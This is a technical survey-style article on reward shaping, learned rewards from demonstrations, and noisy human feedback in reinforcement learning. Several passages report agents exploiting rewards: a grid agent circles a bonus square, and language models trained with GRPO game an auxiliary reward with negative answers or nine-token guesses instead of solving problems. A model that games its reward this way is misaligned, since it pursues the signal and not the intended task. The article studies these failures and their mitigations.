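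In CartPole, the potential-style method failed with good shaping, scoring 9, and got a perfect score with bad shaping. It used the shaping reward as a potential over actions, adding γf(s′, a′) − f(s, a) to the task reward. Gupta and colleagues attribute the failure to discounting, which makes the added term 0.99 × 5 − 5 = −0.05 for two correct pushes in a row. But the program also receives a reward of 1 for every step the pole stays up, so a penalty of 0.05 seems too small to explain the failure.

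The shift in action values that also undermined dynamic potential-based advice has a larger effect. The correct push loses 5 and the wrong push gains 1, which gives the wrong push an advantage of 6 unless the program adds the potential back before choosing. A single wrong push that the program can recover from lowers the reward by far less than 6, so the program learns to do the opposite of the controller. Its score of 8.98 is almost the same as plain addition's score with bad shaping. When the shaping is bad, the same shift gives the correct push an advantage of 6. The perfect score comes from two errors cancelling out, so it is not evidence that the method can cope with bad advice.

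This doesn't explain the zero for the speed reward in MountainCar. Speed is part of the state, so it is a valid potential and doesn't change the best policy. Gupta and colleagues trained with policy-gradient methods, which adjust the probabilities of actions directly. They proved that for such methods, a potential over states leaves the average update unchanged and can make individual updates noisier. On average, then, it doesn't help the program find a rare reward.

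A third task resembled the corridor example. A program had to cross a grid to a goal worth 100, and the designer had added a bonus of 50 for entering the centre square. When the bonus was simply added to the reward, the program learned to circle the centre, repeatedly collecting the bonus without solving the task. BARFI learned a negative weight for the centre, which turned the bonus into a penalty. In another version, the shaping rewarded moving away from the goal near the start and approaching it elsewhere. BARFI learned to reverse the shaping near the start.

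The group also trained a simulated running robot whose reward includes a small penalty for using force. With the standard penalty, the robot learned to run under all the methods. When the group quadrupled the penalty, the robot made progress only under the two versions of BARFI.

### When the task reward is too rare to guide the outer loop

BiPaRS and BARFI both rely on the task reward as a trusted reference, so the designer must have specified it correctly. The program must also receive it often enough during training for the outer loop to distinguish good weights from bad ones.

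Cart-pole easily meets the second condition, because an untrained program soon drops the pole. The condition can fail in the corridor. A robot that loops between squares 0 and 1 never reaches the goal, so its task return is zero in every episode. If a slightly lower weight still leaves it looping, the return stays zero and the outer loop gets no indication of how to change the weight. The more completely a bad signal controls the robot's behavior, the less information there is for correcting it. This limitation is serious because designers usually add shaping when the task reward is rare.

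The results from MountainCar and the grid show that a reward given only at the goal can be enough in small tasks. But before the outer loop makes its first correction, BARFI goes through a warm-up period in which it collects a batch of episodes and trains the policy on the plain sum of the two rewards. The warm-up lasted 150 episodes in CartPole and the grid, and 50 in MountainCar. If the bad shaping is strong enough to keep the program from reaching the goal in that time, the outer loop starts with no useful evidence.

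BARFI's formula also assumes that inner training has finished before each correction, but Gupta and colleagues ran only 15 policy updates between corrections, starting each time from the previous policy. They argue that a small change in the reward should change the final policy only slightly, so an approximate solution is good enough.

Neither method comes with a proof that it preserves the best policy. Bahrpeyma found no method in the survey that both chooses its shaping by measured return and preserves the best policy exactly. The two properties are compatible in principle, and Bahrpeyma suggests having the program learn only a potential, so that even a badly learned signal cannot change which policy is best.

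### Cost, and successors that avoid the gradient

The outer loop takes a lot of computation. Gupta and colleagues used about 15 to 16 CPU-years (one CPU-year is a single processor thread running for a year) for their experiments, including about 3 for the grid. *A Hessian-Free Actor-Critic Algorithm for Bi-Level Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proposes a way to solve such bi-level problems without the matrix of second derivatives. It treats reward shaping as one application and adds a rule for choosing among policies that are equally good under the shaped reward.

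Another option is to try many rewards instead of using an outer gradient. *Evolutionary Bilevel Reward Shaping for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (Usaratniwart, Gao and colleagues, 2026) does this to train simulated robots that still work when the physics of their environment changes. Its method, GERS, first trains a policy on the original reward. It then generates a set of candidate rewards, trains a copy of the policy on each, and measures how much original reward each copy earns in separate validation environments. The highest-scoring copy becomes the starting point for the next round, and the scores guide the choice of new candidates.

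GERS did better than standard reinforcement learning in new environments. It performed about as well as a method that trained directly on both the training and validation environments, although GERS received only a total score from the validation environments. Its reference is harder to exploit than BARFI's because the policy never trains in the environments that provide the scores. Starting with the original reward also keeps a bad shaping signal out of the first stage, but this only works if the program can learn something from that reward. Usaratniwart and colleagues tested generalisation, not recovery from a deliberately harmful signal.

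Each candidate in GERS needs its own training run, though the runs can happen in parallel. Bahrpeyma points out that two runs with the same reward can also end differently by chance, so a higher score does not always mean a better reward.

Bahrpeyma also describes a 2025 system by Wang and colleagues in which a "teacher" program adjusts the weights of the extra rewards as a "student" program improves. The system did better than hand-designed rewards in simulated navigation and on a physical vehicle driving off-road.

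### Why a small fixed weight can fail in language models

Li, Woo and colleagues (2026) found in *Multi-Reward Hacking* that giving the shaping a small fixed weight, which avoids the need for an outer loop, is unreliable for language models. They trained models on mathematics problems with one reward for a correct answer and another for an unrelated or merely desirable feature.

In one test, models earned extra reward for giving a negative number as the final answer, although only about 5% of the correct answers were negative. Correctness had a weight of 0.9 and the extra reward 0.1. Models were scored on pass@4, the share of test problems for which at least one of four attempts is correct. Qwen3-1.7B, a small open model, scored 0.040, compared with 0.481 when it trained on correctness alone, and nearly all its answers were negative. The larger Qwen3-4B scored 0.616 with the same weights,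 close to its correctness-only score of 0.634. But when the extra reward went to answers under 200 tokens (a token is a word or part of a word), Qwen3-4B scored only 0.213, and its answers shrank to an average of 9 tokens, which is only enough for a guess.

The small weight fails because the training method, GRPO, rescales rewards. It generates a group of answers to each question, subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward, and divides the result by the group's standard deviation. Suppose the model gives eight wrong answers to a hard question, four short and four long. With a weight of 0.1 on brevity, the short answers receive 0.1 and the long ones 0. The average and the standard deviation are both 0.05, so the short answers score +1 and the long ones −1. With a weight of 0.001, they still score +1 and −1. On questions where every answer is wrong, the division cancels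 the weight completely.

Li and colleagues therefore made the extra reward conditional on a correct answer. In their experiments, a wrong answer gets 0 whatever its length, a correct long answer gets 0.5 and a correct short answer gets 1. In BiPaRS terms, the shaping weight is positive when the answer is correct and zero when it is wrong. With this rule, Qwen3-4B scored 0.581 and its answers were 44% shorter than with correctness-only training. In the test with negative answers, it scored 0.632.

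This rule prevents the extra reward from replacing the goal, but it also gives up one of the main uses of shaping, which is to help a model find its first correct answer. A group of entirely wrong answers receives no reward, so shaping can only influence how the model solves problems it already solves some of the time.

### When the reference is itself learned

The correctness reward in these tests compared the model's answer with a known solution. To decide which reward to trust without being told, Li and colleagues also trained a separate copy of the model briefly on each reward and chose the reward that changed the model least. They reasoned that exploiting a shortcut usually requires answers that the original model would almost never give. This method picked the correctness reward in every setting they tried, but they acknowledge that a small change does not guarantee that a reward matches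 the true goal.

Many tasks have no known solution to check against, so the reference must be a judgement. *MetaRubric* (2026) describes a method for training language models with a rubric, a list of criteria that a good answer should meet. After each stage of training, a separate grading pass checks which criteria the model fails. The method then gives more weight to groups of criteria that the model fails more often than average, and less to the others. The grading is independent of the reward used in training, so an error in that reward does not automatically affect the weights.

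The grader can still make errors. Suppose it wrongly fails good answers on one group of criteria, so that the group's failure rate stays 0.4 above average however well the model does. *MetaRubric* multiplies a group's base weight by e raised to an adjustment, and at each stage it adds a fixed fraction of the excess failure rate to that adjustment. If the fraction is 0.5, the adjustment grows by 0.2 per stage, and after five stages the weight is e¹ ≈ 2.7 times its original value. The misgraded criteria keep gaining weight because the model cannot correct the grader's mistake by improving.

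A reward model that scores text in place of people carries a similar risk. Bahrpeyma notes that such a model may be accurate on its training examples and still give high scores to bad outputs once the policy produces text unlike those examples. An outer loop that uses those scores as its reference will favour shaping that leads the policy to those bad outputs.

In the corridor example, the robot's supervisor wrongly rated square 1 at 2. By her ratings, looping through that square forever returns 2/(1 − 0.9025) ≈ 20.5, while walking to the goal returns 2 + 8.57 = 10.57. An outer loop that relied on those ratings would increase the weight of any shaping that encouraged looping.

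## Rewards inferred from demonstrations

In the cases so far, a person supplied the shaping signal. When a program infers a reward by watching an expert, the learned reward can also contain shaping that nobody supplied. This shaping does no harm in the environment where the expert worked, but it can become wrong when the environment changes.

### Why behaviour does not settle the reward

*Inverse reinforcement learning* infers a reward from demonstrations, which are recordings of an expert's behaviour. It searches for a reward that would make this behaviour optimal, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning starts with a reward and searches for a good policy. A designer could copy the expert's policy directly, but a reward may be more useful in a new setting. In *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2024)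 ask whether a designer could use a reward learned from one car in one city to train a policy for another car in another city.

Inferring a reward from demonstrations is difficult because many rewards explain the same behaviour. A constant reward, for example, makes every policy optimal, so it fits any expert. To rule out such rewards, many methods assume that the expert acts with some randomness and chooses better actions more often. They can then estimate how much better one action is than another from how often the expert chooses each.

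Even perfect knowledge of these frequencies is not enough. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, proved that anyone can assign an arbitrary value v(s) to each state and still find a reward that explains the expert's policy π:

r(s, a) = λ log π(a|s) + v(s) − γ × (average of v(s′) after taking a in s),

where λ sets how random the expert is. The terms containing v are a potential-based shaping term with the potential −v. Such a term leaves the best policy unchanged, so the expert would behave in the same way with or without it, and the demonstrations contain no trace of it.

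Counting the unknowns leads to the same conclusion. With five states and two actions, a reward consists of ten numbers. The expert's policy gives only one independent probability per state, because the two action probabilities add up to 1. This leaves five numbers undetermined, one for each state.

### What happens when the exits are swapped

Suppose a robot at a junction can move right to room A or left to room B. The move after that ends the episode and earns 2 from room A or 0 from room B. The expert goes right.

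Suppose the inferred reward also contains a shaping term, with a potential of 5 in room A and 0 everywhere else. With γ = 0.95, the term adds 0.95 × 5 = 4.75 for entering room A and subtracts 5 for leaving it. If the program stores its reward by state and action, it records 4.75 for "right" at the junction. For the move out of room A, which has a reward of 2 without shaping, it records 2 − 5 = −3. Someone then swaps the exits, so that "right" leads to room B instead of room A.

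| Move at the junction | True return | Return under the learned reward |
|---|---|---|
| Right, before the swap (room A) | 1.90 | 1.90 |
| Left, before the swap (room B) | 0 | 0 |
| Right, after the swap (room B) | 0 | 4.75 |
| Left, after the swap (room A) | 1.90 | −2.85 |

Before the swap, the two rewards agree exactly, so comparing the learned reward with the expert's behaviour would not reveal a problem. After the swap, the robot still goes right, but now it gains the 4.75 and never loses the 5 for leaving room A. The error arises because the learned reward attached the difference in potential to the actions. The terms would still cancel if the program looked up the potential of the room the robot actually entered.

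*Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Fu, Luo and Levine, 2017) gives a similar example in which the robot returns to the junction after each visit. Once the exits are swapped, the learned reward leads the robot to the bad state on every round.

The error can be arbitrarily large. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) proves that for any true reward, another reward can look identical in the training environment but take any chosen value for actions whose outcomes have since changed. In the junction example, a potential of 500 would fit the demonstrations as well as a potential of 5.

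### Separating the goal from the shaping

Fu and colleagues proposed a method, *adversarial inverse reinforcement learning* (AIRL), that learns the shaping separately so that the designer can discard it. It trains a policy together with a *discriminator*, a program that estimates whether a move came from the expert or from the policy. Training repeats three steps:

1. The policy acts in the environment, and the program records its moves.
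2. The discriminator learns to tell these moves from the expert's.
3. The policy trains on a reward that is higher for moves the discriminator attributes to the expert.

The discriminator's estimate has a fixed form:

D = exp(f) / (exp(f) + π(a|s)),

where f is a learned function and π(a|s) is the probability that the current policy takes the action. The policy's reward is log D − log(1 − D), which simplifies to f − log π(a|s). The second part encourages the policy to keep some randomness.

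In the ideal case, training ends when the policy matches the expert. The discriminator's best output is then D = ½, so exp(f) equals the expert's probability of taking the action. If the expert goes right 80% of the time, f is log 0.8 ≈ −0.22 for right and log 0.2 ≈ −1.61 for left. A robot trained with this f as its reward learns to repeat the expert's moves, even where they no longer lead to the goal.

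The inferred reward f is the true reward plus a shaping term whose potential is the optimal value of each state, as on Müller and Kudenko's grid. This potential guides the agent well only while the environment stays the same.

Fu and colleagues therefore split f into two parts:

f(s, s′) = g(s) + γh(s′) − h(s).

Here h is a learned potential and g is the reward the designer keeps. The split works only if g cannot depend on the action. If it could, g might include the 4.75 for "right" while h stayed at zero, and the discriminator would work just as well. A g that depends only on the state is the same for both moves at the junction, so any difference between them must come from h.

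### The theorem and its condition

Fu and colleagues call a learned reward *disentangled* from a set of environments if it has the same optimal policy as the true reward in each of them. The environments share states and actions but differ in where the actions lead.

Their theorem assumes that the true reward depends only on the state, that the learned reward also depends only on the state and reproduces the optimal policy in training, and that the training environment is *decomposable*. Under these assumptions, the learned reward is disentangled for all environments of this kind. They also proved a converse, that a reward disentangled for all of them must depend only on the state.

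Decomposability describes which states a learner can compare. Two states are linked if the robot could reach either of them in one move from the same state. If A is linked to B and B to C, then A is also linked to C. An environment is decomposable if every state is linked to every other.

The condition matters because a reward that depends only on the state can still contain some shaping. When actions have deterministic outcomes, such a reward can include the term γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) only if the term is the same for every action available in s, so all the states the robot can reach from s in one step must have the same potential. If all states are linked, they share one potential, and the term is a constant that doesn't affect the best policy.

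The corridor of five squares is decomposable only because of its wall. From square 0 the robot can stay or move to square 1, which links an even square to an odd one. *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes a grid that is not decomposable, because every move takes the robot to a neighbouring square. If the grid is coloured like a chessboard, squares are linked only to others of the same colour.

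A learned reward could then contain an extra −1 on every white square and 0.95 on every black one. With γ = 0.95, these extras cancel as long as the robot changes colour on every move. In a new grid where the robot can stand still, it could wait on a black square and collect an extra 0.95 per step for ever, a return of 19. Adding a "stay" action to the training grid would have prevented this by linking the two colours.

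### Tests in changed environments

To test AIRL, Fu and colleagues trained experts on a known reward, which they hid from the algorithm. They then changed the environment and trained a new policy on the reward AIRL had learned.

The first test of AIRL used randomly generated problems with 16 states and four actions, in which any action taken in one particular state earned a reward of 1. When AIRL's reward term, g, depended only on the state, AIRL recovered the true reward, and a policy trained on it was optimal after the transition probabilities changed. When g could also depend on the action, the new policy did only marginally better than acting at random.

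In the second test, a point had to reach a goal in a small maze. The route around a wall was on the left during training and on the right during evaluation. Only AIRL with a state-only reward consistently led the point to the goal. Rewards that depended on the action encouraged the point to take the old route, which was now blocked.

The third test used a simulated four-legged robot that had learned to run forwards. Fu and colleagues then shrank and disabled its two front legs. The scores are averages over five runs.

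| What guided the robot after the change | Score |
|---|---|
| True reward | 315.5 |
| AIRL, state-only reward | 130.3 |
| Earlier adversarial method, state-only reward | −43.4 |
| Policy copied from the expert | −58.8 |

With AIRL's reward, the robot learned to turn to face forwards and crawl on its hind legs. With the alternative methods, it did not move forwards at all. The earlier adversarial method is a weak comparison, because it had also performed badly before the change. AIRL's score was less than half the score achieved with the true reward. The experiment does not show whether this gap came from errors in the learned reward or from that reward being harder to learn from.

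Restricting the reward to states can also lower performance. On HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot, AIRL scored 1,839.8 with an unrestricted reward and 891.9 with a state-only one, in the same environment as the expert. The true reward penalizes the use of force, which depends on the action, so a state-only reward cannot fully represent it.

### Disputes over when rewards transfer

Fu and colleagues considered all their test environments decomposable, but *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* could not determine whether standard benchmarks such as simulated robots and Atari games are decomposable. It also states the recovery theorem only for environments where the outcome of each action is certain.

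The argument is weaker when transitions are random, because the hidden shaping term then depends only on the *average* potential of the next states, so these states no longer need to have the same potential. In the extreme case, the robot has a single action, which can move it to any state at random. All the states are linked, but the expert never makes a choice, so the demonstrations contain no information about the reward.

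*Rethinking Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2024) lists several studies that found poor transfer with AIRL. It proposes replacing decomposability with the condition that the rank of P − I must be one less than the number of states. Here P is the matrix of probabilities of moving between states under the expert's policy, and I is the identity matrix. In effect, there must be only one group of states in which the robot can end up staying for good.

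Zhang, Zhou and Zhou (2024) argue in *On Reward Transferability in Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that large environments almost always meet this rank condition, and they blame the poor transfer on the choice of training algorithm. They recommend learning the reward with an algorithm that uses only the current policy's moves, then training the new policy with one that also reuses old moves. In five tests with mazes and four-legged robots, this combination came close to training on the true reward. The tests clearly show that the choice of algorithm matters, but not that the rank condition is sufficient.

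An example from Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour shows that an inferred reward can fail in a new environment even when the original environment is decomposable and meets the rank condition. The original environment has two states, one with a reward of 1 and the other with a reward of 0. Whatever the expert does, the next state is the one with a reward of 0 with probability 0.75. Since the expert's choices make no difference, a reward with the opposite sign explains them perfectly. In a new environment where actions do matter, a robot trained on the reversed reward learns to avoid the state it should seek.

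A better remedy is to watch experts pursue the same goal in different environments. In the junction example, a single demonstration after the swap would expose the error, because the expert would go left while the learned reward favours going right. Cao and colleagues proved that experts' policies in two sufficiently different environments determine the reward up to a constant, and that policies under two different discount factors can also do so. Their result assumes that those policies are known exactly.

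When the number of demonstrations is limited, the environments must differ by more than a little. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour added a second environment to their example, in which one action slightly changes the odds. Any such difference is enough in theory to identify the reward, but in practice the reversed reward still explains both experts almost perfectly. They therefore replaced the yes-or-no condition with a measure of how much two environments differ. The learned reward transfers to any environment if that difference is large enough and the reward explains both experts closely enough. With one expert, they could guarantee transfer only to small changes in the environment.

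Zhan, Wang and colleagues (2024) handle random outcomes differently in *Enhancing Inverse Reinforcement Learning through Encoding Dynamic Information in Reward Shaping*. Their method learns a model of where actions lead and uses the average potential of the predicted next states in the shaping term. It imitated experts better than existing methods in simulated robot tasks with random outcomes. But its main reward term can depend on the action, so the method lacks the restriction that keeps shaping out of g.

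### Training fresh agents on a learned reward

A learned reward can fail even if the environment stays the same. Fu and colleagues found that rewards learned alongside a policy tend to fit that policy's current behaviour and lose the signal that guided it earlier. This makes it hard to train a new policy from scratch with the final reward. To reduce the problem, they also trained the discriminator on samples of the policy's behaviour from the previous 20 training iterations.

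McKinney, Krueger and colleagues (2023) tested for this failure directly in *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*. They learned the reward from comparisons between short clips of behaviour, not from demonstrations, but still trained it together with the policy. They then froze the reward, trained new agents on it from random starting points, and scored those agents by the true reward.

One HalfCheetah experiment kept the number of comparisons at 2,000 and varied how long the original agent trained, up to 8 million steps. Each training length produced ten learned rewards, and five fresh agents trained on each reward. The longer the original agent trained, the better it performed and the worse the fresh agents did. A simulated judge based the comparisons on the true reward, so none of the feedback was deliberately bad.

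McKinney and colleagues suggest that the clips caused the harm. In the longest runs, most clips showed good running, so the reward model learned little about the clumsy movements a new agent starts with. They did not test this explanation separately, and longer training caused no such harm in a small grid.

In a larger grid, an agent earned reward for staying in one of two rooms. Because it rarely visited the other room, the reward model had little data from there and sometimes gave it high scores by mistake. Some new agents trained on this reward model then earned almost no true reward. Averaging five reward models reduced these errors, and every new agent did at least as well as the original one. The original agents performed about equally well with one model or five, so testing only them would not have revealed the problem.

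A designer who needs a policy only for the training environment can keep the original agent and discard the reward. Anyone who wants to reuse the reward should test it by training new agents on it, but their success can also be misleading. If an episode ends when a robot falls, a constant positive reward for every step can teach it to hop competently, even though the reward contains no information about hopping. *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* therefore recommends comparing methods in episodes of fixed length.

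## Human trainers who reward the wrong action

People can often judge how well a task is done even if they cannot demonstrate it themselves. A trainer can watch a program act and press one key to approve of what it has just done or another to disapprove. In some methods this feedback is the program's only training signal, so the trainer's mistakes become part of the reward it learns.

### TAMER and its model of approval

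Knox and Stone (2009), in *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement*, introduced TAMER, which uses no task reward at all. The program learns a model, Ĥ(s, a), that predicts how strongly the trainer will approve of action a in state s, and it takes the action with the highest prediction. Each time the trainer responds, it updates the model:

new prediction = old prediction + step size × (approval received − old prediction).

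If the trainer doesn't respond, the program leaves the model alone, because the trainer may have looked away or may be satisfied.

TAMER also predicts only the trainer's next response, without adding up future approval. Knox and Stone reasoned that an attentive trainer has already considered an action's long-term effects when judging it.

Nine people trained the program to play Tetris, and by the third game it cleared about 66 lines per game. Some other methods eventually cleared hundreds of thousands of lines, but they learned nothing in their first 100 games or more. Nineteen people trained it on the hill-climbing task, where the trainer's skill mattered. It did better than a program that learned from the task reward alone when the best five people trained it, but somewhat worse than a well-tuned version of that program when the worst five did.

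### How mistakes enter the model and spread

Tetris has too many positions for a trainer to comment on each one, so the model has to apply what it learns in one position to others like it. Mistakes spread the same way. Suppose the corridor robot predicts approval by adding two numbers, one for the direction of the move and one for that direction on the current square. All the numbers start at 0 and the step size is 0.25. The trainer mistakenly gives +1 for moving left on square 2. Both numbers rise by 0.25, so the prediction for moving left becomes 0.5 on square 2 and 0.25 on every other square. The prediction for moving right is still 0, so the robot now prefers to move left everywhere, including on squares where the trainer has never responded.

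Late approval goes to the wrong action. In the hill-climbing task, the program acted about every 0.15 seconds, too fast for anyone to judge single moves. Knox and Stone therefore divided the credit from each response among the recent moves, assuming that any delay between 0.2 and 0.6 seconds was equally likely. If a response arrives just as a move ends, that move gets no credit, the one before it gets 25%, and the two before that get 37.5% each. If the trainer meant to reward a single move, at least 62.5% of the credit therefore goes to other moves. This does little harm while the program keeps doing the same thing, but it does more if the program has just switched from a good action to a bad one. If the trainer takes 0.7 seconds to respond, the intended move gets no credit.

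Delay and inconsistency are still problems in robot training. *GAINS* (2026) concerns robots whose human supervisor can take over the controls. It treats the decision to take over as partly random, because slow reactions or differences in judgement may lead a supervisor to step in at different times in similar situations.

### Praise for improvement

Knox and Stone suspected that trainers raise their standards as a program improves, but did not test this. *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues, 2017) tested it by asking online workers to train a virtual dog to reach a yellow square quickly without crossing green ones. The experimenters told each worker that their dog was already bad, alright or good at the task. In the first two episodes, the bad dog walked straight across the green squares, the alright dog took a detour around them and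 the good dog took the shortest safe route. In the third, every dog took the detour.

The workers rated each step from −50 to 50. All the dogs took the same first step in the third episode, but the workers rated it 9.8 on average for the bad dog, −18.3 for the alright dog and −10.8 for the good one. They judged the step against what they expected of the dog, so no fixed reward for that step can fit all three groups. *Quantifying the Effect of Feedback Frequency in Interactive Reinforcement Learning* (2022) cites earlier evidence that people mostly use approval to communicate, rather than as a reward for the learner to collect.

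Trainers also praise an action less once it becomes routine. A program that treats approval as an ordinary reward then receives 0 where it used to receive 1, as if the action had become less valuable. TAMER ignores silence, but weaker praise has a similar effect. MacGlashan and colleagues showed this with a TurtleBot, a small wheeled robot. They used many rapid rewards to train it to stay still when it saw a ball, then trained it to move forward when it saw a cylinder. When they showed it both objects, it correctly stayed still, but after they gave it a single reward for this, it moved forward.

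The trainer praised the robot for staying, which was the right action, but the robot stopped doing it because the update rule moves a prediction toward the latest reward, even if that lowers it. Suppose the rapid rewards had raised the prediction for staying to 5, and the prediction for moving forward was 3. With a step size of 0.6, a single reward of 1 changes the prediction for staying to 5 + 0.6 × (1 − 5) = 2.6, which is below the prediction for moving forward.

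### Treating approval as an advantage

MacGlashan and colleagues proposed a method called COACH, which assumes that approval measures how much better an action is than the program's usual behaviour. This quantity is the *advantage*:

A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s),

where Q(s, a) is the expected return if the program takes action a and then follows its current policy, and V(s) is the expected return if it follows that policy from the start.

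In the corridor, suppose the robot always moves right except on square 3, where it sometimes moves left and has to come back. Moving right from square 3 is always worth 10, but its advantage shrinks as the robot learns to do it:

| Chance of moving right from square 3 | Expected return from square 3 | Advantage of moving right |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5.33 | 4.67 |
| 50% | 9.11 | 0.89 |
| 90% | 9.89 | 0.11 |
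| 100% | 10 | 0 |

A trainer who gradually stops praising the move is therefore giving accurate feedback. The advantage also explains the ratings of the dogs. A detour is better than walking across the green squares, so it has a positive advantage for a bad dog and a negative one for a good dog.

COACH has no model of approval. It uses each response f to change the policy directly, by adding to the policy's parameters

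learning rate × f × (gradient of π(a|s)) ÷ π(a|s).

The gradient is the direction that makes the action more likely. Dividing by the action's probability, π(a|s), keeps actions from gaining more just because the program takes them more often. Any praise, however weak, makes an action more likely, and silence changes nothing. MacGlashan and colleagues showed that if the trainer's feedback equals the advantage, the policy converges to a local optimum, which no small change would improve.

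COACH learned five behaviours on the TurtleBot, which chose an action every 33 milliseconds, and took under two minutes for each. TAMER learned the three simpler behaviours but failed on the two that combined several skills. The only trainer was one of the researchers, who knew how COACH worked, so the test doesn't show how well COACH would work for other people.

Shah, Halpern and colleagues (2021), in *Convergence of a Human-in-the-Loop Policy-Gradient Algorithm With Eligibility Trace*, found that COACH can perform suboptimally even with advantage feedback. They proposed a variant and proved that it converges with this and two other kinds of feedback. COACH corrects a misreading of good feedback, but neither version protects against a trainer who praises the wrong action, because the praise still makes that action more likely.

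### How many mistakes a program can tolerate

Suppose a trainer approves of right actions with probability t and of wrong ones with probability u. Let c, for correctness, be 1 if the action is right and 0 if it is wrong. Counting approval as 1 and disapproval as 0, the expected approval is

tc + u(1 − c) = u + (t − u)c.

Right actions therefore earn t − u more approval than wrong ones on average. If this gap is positive, a program that picks the action with the highest average approval will eventually pick the right one. If the gap is zero, approval gives no information about which action is right. If it is negative, the program learns to prefer the wrong action.

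When the trainer makes both kinds of mistake at the same rate e, the right action is rewarded with probability t = 1 − e and the wrong action with probability u = e. The gap between them is 1 − 2e, which reaches zero at an error rate of 50%. Learning slows down well before that. The gap is 0.6 for a trainer who is right 80% of the time and 0.1 for one who is right 55% of the time. The program needs about 56 times as many responses from the second trainer to tell the right action from the wrong one with the same confidence.

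A trainer's overall accuracy can be misleading if her error rates for right and wrong actions differ. A strict trainer might approve of 40% of right actions and 10% of wrong ones. If the program already acts correctly 90% of the time, only 45% of her responses are correct, but the program still learns the right action because its approval rate is 30 percentage points higher.

These thresholds apply to programs that compare actions by their average approval, as TAMER does. A program that adds up approval over time can fail even with a large positive gap. Suppose the trainer of the corridor robot gives +1 for approval and −1 for disapproval, and there is no other reward. She approves of 90% of moves to the right and 30% of moves to the left, so the average rewards are 0.8 and −0.4. If she made no mistakes, then with γ = 0.95, walking straight to the goal would return 3.71 and stepping back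 and forth between squares 0 and 1 would return 0.51. With her errors, the returns are 2.97 and 4.31, so the loop becomes the best policy.

The rule also assumes that mistakes are random. Suppose a robot's route has 20 junctions, and the trainer is always right at 19 of them and always wrong at the other. She is right 95% of the time, but at that junction t is 0 and u is 1, so the gap is −1. More feedback from her only strengthens the robot's preference for the wrong turn. If every route to the goal passes through that junction, the robot never arrives.

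### Experiments with wrong feedback

Najar, Sigaud and Chetouani (2020), in *Interactively Shaping Robot Behaviour with Unlabeled Human Instructions*, measured how a simulated teacher's random mistakes affected learning on two simulated tasks, sorting objects and navigating a maze. The teacher judged every action. The table gives the number of steps within which the learner had mastered the task in 99% of 1,000 training sessions.

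| Wrong feedback | Object sorting | Maze |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 503 | 393 |
| 10% | 892 | 871 |
| 30% | 4,065 | 5,681 |
| 50% | Did not learn | Did not learn |

The rule predicts the failure at 50%. At 30%, the robots still learned but took 8 to 14 times as long as with perfect feedback.

Adding a task reward barely helped the maze robot, which still needed 5,163 steps to learn the maze with 30% wrong feedback and still failed at 50%. The teacher commented on every action, so the feedback outweighed the task reward. Correct instructions helped much more, even though the robot had to work out what each one meant. With these instructions and 30% wrong feedback, it learned the maze within 135 steps.

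Yu, Yang and colleagues (2018), in *Learning Shaping Strategies in Human-in-the-loop Interactive Reinforcement Learning*, tested four ways of using feedback alongside a task reward. The program could add the feedback to the reward, add it to its value estimates, use it only to adjust each action's score when choosing, or sometimes follow the trainer's choice. In cart-pole with feedback on every step, all four methods did badly when 50% of the feedback was correct. When 51% was correct, adding the feedback to the reward did slightly better than learning without a trainer. The program received so much feedback that a gap of only two percentage points between correct and wrong feedback was enough to help.

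When Yu and colleagues raised the human reward from 10 to 100 per response in the same task, a few mistakes were enough to do serious harm if the program added feedback to its reward or value estimates. The task reward was only 1 for each step the pole stayed up, so at full weight a single mistaken response counted as much as 100 steps of balancing.

Both studies made the simulated trainer wrong at random, but Yu and colleagues also found systematic mistakes. In a small version of Pac-Man, a game of collecting food while avoiding ghosts, ten volunteers trained the program better than a simulated trainer that always gave the "optimal" answer. The simulated trainer's answers followed only one winning strategy, so it consistently criticised moves that belonged to others. For example, it rarely advised moving towards the ghost, though people sometimes did so to reach food sooner.

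### Treating approval as evidence

Griffith, Subramanian and colleagues, in *Policy Shaping* (2013), proposed using approval as evidence about which action is right, without converting it into a reward. Their method, Advise, assumes that each response is correct with probability C. If an action has received Δ more approvals than disapprovals, the probability that it is right is

C^Δ ÷ (C^Δ + (1 − C)^Δ).

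If the trainer's feedback is correct 80% of the time (C = 0.8), two net approvals make an action 94% likely to be right, compared with 60% if C = 0.55. The program multiplies these probabilities by its own estimates, based on the task reward, of how likely each action is to be best. Feedback from an unreliable trainer therefore has less influence, and nobody has to decide how much reward an approval is worth.

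Griffith and colleagues compared Advise with methods that convert approval into a reward or a score, using simulated trainers in Pac-Man and in Frogger, a road-crossing game. Advise did best in both games when feedback was frequent and correct. When the trainers gave feedback on half the moves and 80% of it was correct, Advise did best in Frogger, but two other methods did better in Pac-Man. Its main strength was that it never did much worse than learning without a trainer, while each of the other methods sometimes did.

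Griffith and colleagues' method depends on a good estimate of C, the probability that a trainer's feedback is correct. When the true value was 0.8, an estimate of 0.55 made the feedback almost useless. An estimate of 1.0 sped up learning in the games they tested, but they warned that overestimating C can lead to a worse policy, especially when feedback is rare.

Later methods estimate C during training. *Online Feature Selection for Activity Recognition using Reinforcement Learning with Multiple Feedback* (2019) estimates it separately for each trainer, so that unreliable trainers have less influence. *Active Query Selection for Crowd-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) also tracks how uncertain each estimate is, which matters when a trainer has given little feedback. The 2025 method uses the program's policy as its initial guess about which actions are right.

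A single C per trainer can't represent a trainer who is right everywhere except at one junction. If her C is 0.95 and she approves of the wrong turn there three times, Advise calculates the odds in favour of that turn as 6,859 to 1 (19³). The program will take the correct turn only if its own experience favours that turn by more than this.

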